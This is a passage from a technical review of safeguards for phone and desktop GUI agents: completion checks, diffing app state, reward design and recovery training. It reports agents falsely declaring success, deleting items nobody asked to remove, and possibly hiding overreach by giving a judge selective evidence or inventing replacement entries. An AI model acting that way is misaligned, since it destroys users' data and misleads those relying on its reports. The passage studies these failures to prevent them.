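In one run, the user wanted a barely visible slide number changed to red. The agent first claimed to be finished when the number was still grey and the file unsaved, so the check rejected the claim. The agent then found a second slide template and changed the colour there too. The check rejected its second claim because the file was still unsaved, and accepted the third after the agent saved the file.

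Han and colleagues compared the agent with and without this check on 361 Linux tasks. Each cell gives the figure without the check first, then the figure with it.

| Model | Step budget | False declarations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 73 → 63 | about 61.6% → 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 98 → 86 | 68.5% → 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 105 → 91 | 68.8% → 71.7% |
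| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 63 → 28 | about 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 97 → 72 | 66.0% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 102 → 100 | 67.3% → 68.8% |

The effect is clearest for Gemini 3 Flash with 15 steps, where the check more than halved the false declarations but lowered the success rate by about 11 points. Both changes are too large to be due to chance. Han and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the steps the check uses. On a smaller set of 60 tasks with a 100-step budget, adding only the check raised the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 27.3, so a phone agent with this check may also need a larger step budget.

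Even the full system remained unreliable. With 100 steps, 91.9% of Sonnet's failures and 86.2% of Gemini's still ended in a false declaration.

### ScopeAct's Review step

ScopeAct is a phone agent in which a large model divides the task into subgoals and a small model chooses the taps. Each subgoal has its own stopping condition, such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed". If the plan omitted something, the small model can meet every condition and still leave the task unfinished. So after the last subgoal, the large model checks the phone against the original request. It can finish only by citing evidence, either text quoted from the screen or a switch or checkbox that is on. If anything is missing, it sets new subgoals.

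Without this Review step, ScopeAct's success rate on AndroidWorld fell from 96.3% to 74.4% with a limit of 100 actions, and from 81.0% to 64.7% under the official limits. These drops overstate the value of checking, because removing Review also removed the agent's last chance to submit an answer when the user had asked a question.

Zhang therefore made a fairer comparison on the 254 runs that required no answer and in which the version without Review had completed all its subgoals. That version succeeded in 77.2% of them, compared with 98.8% for the full system. The full system solved 56 tasks that the version without Review failed, and the reverse happened once. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

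The result still doesn't measure checking alone. Review set further subgoals in 215 of the 348 runs, and the planner may leave work for Review when it has to read a screen before planning the rest. The result is good evidence for returning to the original request once the plan is finished, but it doesn't show how many false claims of completion Review catches, because Zhang reports no false-completion rate.

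### Look for changes nobody asked for

Coati, VLAA-GUI and ScopeAct check whether the requested result exists, but they have no general test for unrequested changes. Suppose an agent deletes two duplicate taxi expenses and then the $24.00 ride. Exactly one $18.50 entry remains, as the user wanted, so the run could pass all three checks.

*SCOUT* (2026) describes a check for computer agents, with separate verdicts on completion and safety. If the safety verdict is "unsafe", the agent starts again from the original state. This requires restoring that state, which a test environment can do but a user's phone usually can't.

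To catch extra deletions, the host can list the items before the first change and again at the end. It then makes three comparisons:

- removed items = items before − items after
- extra deletions = removed items − approved deletions
- missing deletions = approved deletions − removed items

The host has to count identical entries separately. In the taxi example, the first list contains three $18.50 rides, the $24.00 ride and the lunch, and the last list contains one $18.50 ride and the lunch. The agent removed two $18.50 rides and the $24.00 ride. Subtracting the two approved deletions leaves the $24.00 ride, so the host reports an extra deletion. An edited entry would appear as one removal and one addition.

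The host should build both lists from the app, because a list the agent writes from memory could repeat its mistake. An agent that sets the scope of a request in advance has to read the items anyway, so the main extra work is the second reading. Some additions may not be errors, such as an email that arrived during the run.

This is a small version of the full state comparison that simulators allow, and what it covers depends on the data the host can read:

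| Data | Access for a host installed as an ordinary app |
|---|---|
| Items an app displays | Yes, though it may have to scroll, and some apps provide only a picture |
| System settings, such as dark theme | Yes, for many settings |
| Contacts | Yes, with the user's permission |
| Photos and events in Android's shared storage | Yes, with permission, but some apps keep their own separate copies |
| An app's private database | No, this normally requires adb with root (administrator) access |
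| Data on a company's server | Only what the app displays |

An expense app usually keeps its entries in a private database, so the host has to read them from the screen. The host should also check any other app the agent opened, for example by looking for newly sent messages.

### End the run at the first verified success

A check that runs only when the agent reports the task done can't prevent a late stop, because an agent that doesn't detect that it has finished won't report it. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) records such a case from a three-week study of eight blind people who used a desktop agent. The agent created a new sheet in Excel but didn't report the task done, and it kept pressing the same control and adding more sheets. Stopping errors of all kinds affected 17.6% of the 431 tasks that GPT-5 partly completed.

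The host should therefore start the check itself when the task may be complete. For the taxi request, it can count the matching entries after each deletion, which takes little work, and run the full check when only one remains. If every condition holds, the host should end the run at once, even if the model has already proposed another action. Coati's host similarly stops a planned loop at the requested number of items. VLAA-GUI leaves the decision to the model, but instructs it in the prompt to declare success as soon as the conditions hold, with "no extra cleanup steps".

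If the check wrongly rejects a finished task, the agent can stop too late. For example, if the check misses that both duplicates are gone, the agent goes back to work and may look for something else to delete. After a rejection, the host should let the agent delete only approved items that are still in the app. If none are left and the check still can't confirm the result, the run should end as unverified.

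### Keep the check from changing anything

A check that opens pages can alter the phone. Wang and colleagues instruct their inspecting agent not to complete or repair the task, but note that inspection changes the state of the app. Opening a message, for example, may mark it as read. When Coati opened tasks one by one to read their due dates, it had to go through a dialog about discarding changes to leave each one, and a wrong tap there could have saved an unwanted edit. Even a tool that only reads the screen can interfere with the agent. Ying and colleagues found that checking results with uiautomator, an Android testing tool, suspended the agent's accessibility service.

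The check should start with evidence the host already has. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) looks at the final screenshot first, then at earlier ones, and interacts with the device only if the screenshots don't show whether the task is done. A phone host could follow the same order and limit interaction to scrolling, going back and opening pages. It should block save, send and delete buttons during the check, even if the checking model proposes pressing them.

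The check can also stop at the first clear failure. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 called for a comparison of all the slides and reached no verdict. The trained judge looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

If the host can't confirm the result without risking another change, it should tell the user what it did and what it couldn't confirm: "I deleted two taxi expenses of $18.50 from 3 March, but I couldn't reopen the list to confirm that everything else is still there."

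## Train the model to stay in scope and stop correctly

The host's checks catch a wrong action after the model has chosen it, whereas training can make the model less likely to choose it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the actions from high-scoring attempts.

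A reward based only on the requested result doesn't penalize an agent for doing more than it was asked. Suppose an agent gets 1 if the two duplicate taxi expenses are gone and 0 if they aren't. An agent that deletes only the duplicates gets 1, but so does one that also deletes the $24.00 ride. If the model happens to take the second approach more often, training will reinforce it.

An AI judge can leave the same gap. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes a simple baseline prompt that has the judge check whether the phone agent achieved the primary objective, "not the path taken". Actions after completion don't count against the agent unless they undo the result. A reward based on this prompt would not penalize most late stops, and probably not the missing ride either.

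### MobileGym's reward

Wu and colleagues can penalise both kinds of error because their simulator lists every change. Their reward starts from the agent's progress, the share of the task's parts that it completed, which lies between 0 and 1. The program then multiplies this by a factor for each error:

| Error | Factor |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches the goal but also makes unexpected changes | 0.8 |
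| The agent makes some progress, then falsely declares success | 0.8 |
| The agent reaches the goal, then reports that it can't do the task | 0.5 |
| The agent reaches the goal, then keeps acting until the host cuts it off | 0.5 |

A further penalty covers mistakes in the answer form.

Wu and colleagues don't say whether a run with side effects also counts as a false completion. They define a false completion as a declaration of completion "without success", but they don't say whether full success requires that nothing else changed. They describe an agent that completes the requested goal while sending an unintended message, which suggests that they treat side effects and false completions separately. The table below gives both possible rewards for that case, assuming that each duplicate is half of the task.

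| Run | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes both duplicates and declares success | 1 | 1.0 |
| Deletes both duplicates and the $24.00 ride, then declares success | 1 × 0.8, or 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.64 |
| Deletes one duplicate and declares success | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Deletes both duplicates, then opens and closes entries until the host cuts it off | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty is 0.2 or 0.36 for the stray deletion and 0.5 for the late stop. For most users the deletion should carry the larger penalty, since a deleted expense may be gone for good while a late stop may waste a few minutes. Wu and colleagues don't explain the weights, but one possible reason is that a deletion does no lasting harm in a simulator, which resets after every run. A mild penalty also does less damage when the program flags a harmless change by mistake.

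The weights can even reward overreach. An agent that deletes one duplicate and honestly reports that it can't continue scores 0.5, less than an agent that finishes the task but also deletes the $24.00 ride. Reversing this order would require a factor below 0.5 for the stray deletion. A developer could keep 0.8 for changes the user can easily undo and use a much lower factor, such as 0.2, for permanent deletions and sent messages.

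Two other errors carry no extra penalty. The factor for unexpected changes applies only if the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that deletes one duplicate and the $24.00 ride, then declares success, scores the same 0.4 as one that does the same but leaves the ride alone. The penalty for false completion also has no effect on an agent that made no progress, because 0.8 × 0 is 0. This gap is serious if phone agents resemble the household agents in VIGIL, which made most of their false reports of success after making no measurable progress.

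### How the penalties reach the model

Wu and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that runs the same task several times from the same starting point and compares the results. In its standard form, run i with reward R(i) gets the score

A(i) = (R(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive score makes the run's actions more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the other runs in the group. Take a group of eight, the size that Wu and colleagues used, and assume that a stray deletion reduces the reward to 0.8:

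- **Seven clean successes and one run with a stray deletion.** The mean is 0.975, and the run with the deletion scores about −2.6, so training strongly discourages it. A factor of 0.5 would give the same score, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.
- **Six runs with no progress, one clean success and one run with a stray deletion.** The mean is 0.225. The clean run scores about 2.0 and the run with the deletion about 1.5, so training makes both more likely.
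- **Eight runs with the same stray deletion.** All the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the group.

These penalties work best once the model usually succeeds. Early in training, a model that rarely finishes a task may learn the careless route along with the correct one. A stricter factor would help in that case. If the run with the deletion earned only 0.1, it would score slightly below average.

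### What the training achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on 160 tasks separate from the 256 test tasks. Training took only ten steps, each with eight runs of 12 tasks. Overall success on the test tasks rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. It rose from 71.2% to 92.5% on the easiest tasks and from 12.3% to 37.7% on moderate ones, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on the hardest.

On the 59 tasks repeated on a real phone, the success rate rose from 32.2% for the original model to 72.9% for the trained one, a gain of 40.7 percentage points. The gain on the same tasks in the simulator was 42.8 points, so 95.1% of it carried over to the phone.

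That figure covers only tasks on which at least one version had succeeded in two or more of four simulated runs, excluding eight that Wu and colleagues couldn't reproduce safely or fairly on the phone. They also tried 15 of the 189 tasks that neither version could do reliably in the simulator, and both versions failed all 15 on the phone.

The close match between simulator and phone also hides some differences that largely cancel out in the total. According to the project page by Wu and colleagues, the untrained model almost always solved 18 of the tasks in the simulator (95.8%) but succeeded on them only 61.1% of the time on the phone. It almost never solved another 23 tasks in the simulator (2.2%) but succeeded on them 17.4% of the time on the phone. The trained model's simulator and phone results were closer in every group, differing by at most about seven percentage points.

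The paper does not report how often the trained model caused side effects or falsely declared success, and the project's leaderboard leaves both cells blank. There is also no comparison with a model trained without the penalties, so the effect of the penalties themselves has not been shown.

Training could also have raised the rates of both errors. AutoGLM-Phone-9B, which succeeds about as often as the trained model, made both errors more often than the untrained model did.

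### Train the agent to prove its work

MobileGym's reward requires access to the stored data, which developers rarely have for commercial apps. *SmartSnap* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) describes a method that instead uses an AI judge and requires the agent to prove that it has done the task.

1. The agent carries out the task.
2. It looks back through the run and selects the steps that prove the result. Each piece of evidence consists of an action and the screen or tool response that followed. The agent submits only step numbers, so it can't reword what happened.
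3. If the run contains no good proof, the agent takes extra actions to produce some. After adding an expense, for example, it can open the list that shows the new entry.
4. The judge receives the request, the agent's closing message and the selected evidence. It accepts a claim of success only if the evidence proves it, and assumes that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen.

The reward is the sum of four parts:

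R = R(format) + R(validity) + R(complete) + R(concise)

The format part penalises a badly formatted submission. The validity part gives a small bonus, such as 0.5, for relevant evidence, even if it shows that the agent failed. The completion part is 1 for a proven success and 0 otherwise. The last part deducts a little for each piece of evidence.

Before the deduction for length, a proven success earns 1.5 and an honest report of failure with relevant evidence earns 0.5. A false claim of success with relevant evidence also earns 0.5 when the judge rejects it. If the judge wrongly accepts one false claim in ten, such claims earn 0.6 on average, more than an honest report of failure. A developer who wants to reduce false claims of success should therefore penalize rejected claims.

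The Youtu-Agent Team tested the method on AndroidLab, a benchmark with 138 tasks in nine apps. Compared with prompting alone, it improved performance by up to 26.08% for models with 8 billion parameters and 16.66% for models with 30 billion. These gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples, so they don't isolate the value of collecting evidence. They also measure success, which can rise even if the share of declarations that are false doesn't fall.

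The judge's strictest rule, that anything missing from the evidence didn't happen, lets an agent hide overreach. Suppose the agent deletes both duplicates and the $24.00 ride, but submits evidence of only the two correct deletions. The judge must assume that the third didn't happen, and the agent even benefits slightly from submitting less evidence. The host could prevent this by adding its own lists of the expenses before and after the run. It should also restrict the extra actions the agent takes to produce proof, as it would during a completion check.

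### Requests the agent should not carry out

Sometimes an agent should stop before its first tap. If a user asks an agent to delete the duplicate lunch expense but the app contains only one lunch expense, an agent that assumes the duplicate exists may delete the only record.

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two kinds of faulty request. Some requests contradict themselves, such as one to save a file by clicking the delete button, and others don't match the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue. The correct response to either kind is to end the task and report failure. The researchers created these requests by altering ordinary ones from existing datasets, so they could compare an agent's responses to both versions on the same screenshot.

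On average, ten untreated models chose the right action for more than 70% of ordinary requests but fewer than 10% of faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on self-contradictory requests, at 31.5%, while several models scored below 5%. Huang and colleagues call this failure over-compliance. Some models never checked whether the request made sense. Others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but acted anyway, so a rule that only tells the model to look for problems may not be enough.

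Their remedy, ConflictGuard, has two parts, and neither retrains the model. One is an instruction to check the request against logic and the screen before acting. The other, called steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs. At each layer, a model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers. Huang and colleagues compared these numbers for 300 pairs of ordinary and faulty requests of each kind, and found a direction in which they typically shift when a request is faulty. They also found a direction that separates ending the task from tapping. At run time, the program applies two formulas:

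m = 1 if cos(h, d₁) > θ₁ or cos(h, d₂) > θ₂, and otherwise m = 0

h′ = h + m × α × v

Here h is the model's current internal activity, and d₁ and d₂ are the directions for the two kinds of conflict. The cosine measures how closely h points in each direction. If the cosine for d₁ exceeds the threshold θ₁, or the cosine for d₂ exceeds θ₂, the program adds the stopping direction v, with strength α, at selected layers. Otherwise the activity stays the same.

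Each cell in the table shows the share of correct actions for the untreated model, then with the instruction alone, then with both parts.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Self-contradictory | Don't fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6 → 73.8 → 71.4% | 0.9 → 2.2 → 44.2% | 2.0 → 4.0 → 66.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6 → 77.2 → 76.8% | 5.2 → 23.8 → 46.0% | 5.0 → 23.6 → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.0 → 73.4 → 70.4% | 9.9 → 34.6 → 41.0% | 6.6 → 28.4 → 50.2% |
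| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 → 73.2 → 70.8% | 9.6 → 39.4 → 69.0% | 13.2 → 42.2 → 71.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 → 76.6 → 76.4% | 9.4 → 47.0 → 84.2% | 7.4 → 36.6 → 71.4% |

Steering needs access to the model's internal activity, so a developer who rents a closed model can use only the instruction. The instruction alone raised GPT-5's score from 4.4% to 50.6% on self-contradictory requests and from 1.1% to 48.4% on requests that didn't fit the screen, with no loss on ordinary requests. The same instruction had little effect on UI-Venus. A written rule can make a large difference to when an agent stops, at least if the model is capable enough to apply it.

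With both parts, the success rate on ordinary requests fell by 0.8 to 4.6 points. Each test covers only one screen, but a phone agent makes a new decision on every screen, so wrong stops could add up over a run. If Qwen3-VL-4B's whole 4.6-point loss came from stopping wrongly, and the chance were the same at each step, about 38% of ten-step runs would end early (1 − 0.954¹⁰). For Qwen3-VL-32B, which lost 1.0 point, about 10% would. The true figures are probably lower, since some of the loss may come from other mistakes, but a developer should measure early stops over whole runs before using the method. Applying it only to the first screen and before irreversible actions would reduce the risk.

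### Recovery after a first error

An agent that makes a mistake should notice it and recover. To measure this separately from ordinary success, Lim and colleagues started tests from an earlier agent's first error and gave the new agent the history of the run. People had checked 80 of the cases, and an AI model had checked another 312.

GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model trained to operate screens, succeeded in 40.0% of the 80 cases when it started after an error, compared with 56.3% when it started the same tasks from the beginning. Gemini Flash 3.0 succeeded in 27.5% after an error and 40.0% from the beginning. Inside MobileRun, a framework that adds planning and checks, the same Gemini model recovered in 67.5% of cases. The newer Gemini Flash 3.8 did about as well after an error (53.8%) as from the beginning (51.3%).

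Explicit reasoning did not reliably improve recovery. Switching it on lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's recovery rate from 30.0% to 17.5% but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 27.5% to 45.0%. Lim and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model learned to reason on tasks that involve operating screens. Their results fit this explanation, but the models also differ in many other ways.

Across the 312 cases, returning the phone to its state before the error raised success by 8.8 points when the error came within the first few steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after at least seven steps. Taking a single good recovery action instead of a bad one made no useful difference after early errors but added 5.9 points after late ones. A host usually can't rewind a user's phone after a deletion, so suggesting a specific next step, such as "tap Undo", may be the best help it can give.

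Lim and colleagues also built a training set of 8,499 situations from recorded runs. Some come from just before or just after an error, and others from successful runs. Labels mark the situations where the goal is already complete and the agent should stop, so the set could help with late stops as well. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on samples from the set, using a separate reward model to score each proposed action instead of running it on a phone.

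| Training examples | Success from a clean start | Success after an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| General examples only | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Situations after an error only | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 40% general, 35% after an error, 25% just before one | 27.7% | 26.2% |

Training only on situations after an error gave the best recovery but slightly worse performance from a clean start. The mixture improved both. But these percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 65, so the mixture seems to have solved only five more tasks from a clean start and three more after an error, which could be due to chance.

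### Could recovery training teach harmful repairs?

An agent that learns to keep going after a mistake may also learn to hide or worsen it. Suppose it deletes the $24.00 ride by accident, then types in a new entry with the same amount and date. The list looks right, but the receipt is gone and the user doesn't know. In the run where a false message led an agent to erase every recipe, the agent was also trying to repair a supposed fault.

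It isn't known whether recovery training makes such repairs more common, but there are reasons to take the possibility seriously. Lim and colleagues count a recovery as successful if the task passes AndroidWorld's check, and some of those checks don't cover unrelated changes. The researchers also include only errors from which the agent can still complete the task, so it gets no practice at stopping to report damage it can't undo. Their reward model picked the better of two recovery actions in only 49 of 100 pairs, about the same as chance.

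A team could test this by starting runs with the $24.00 ride already deleted and no way to restore it. The model should finish deleting the duplicates, if that is still safe, and tell the user about the missing ride. The team should run the model before and after recovery training, compare the stored data each time, and count invented entries, new deletions and closing messages that don't mention the loss.
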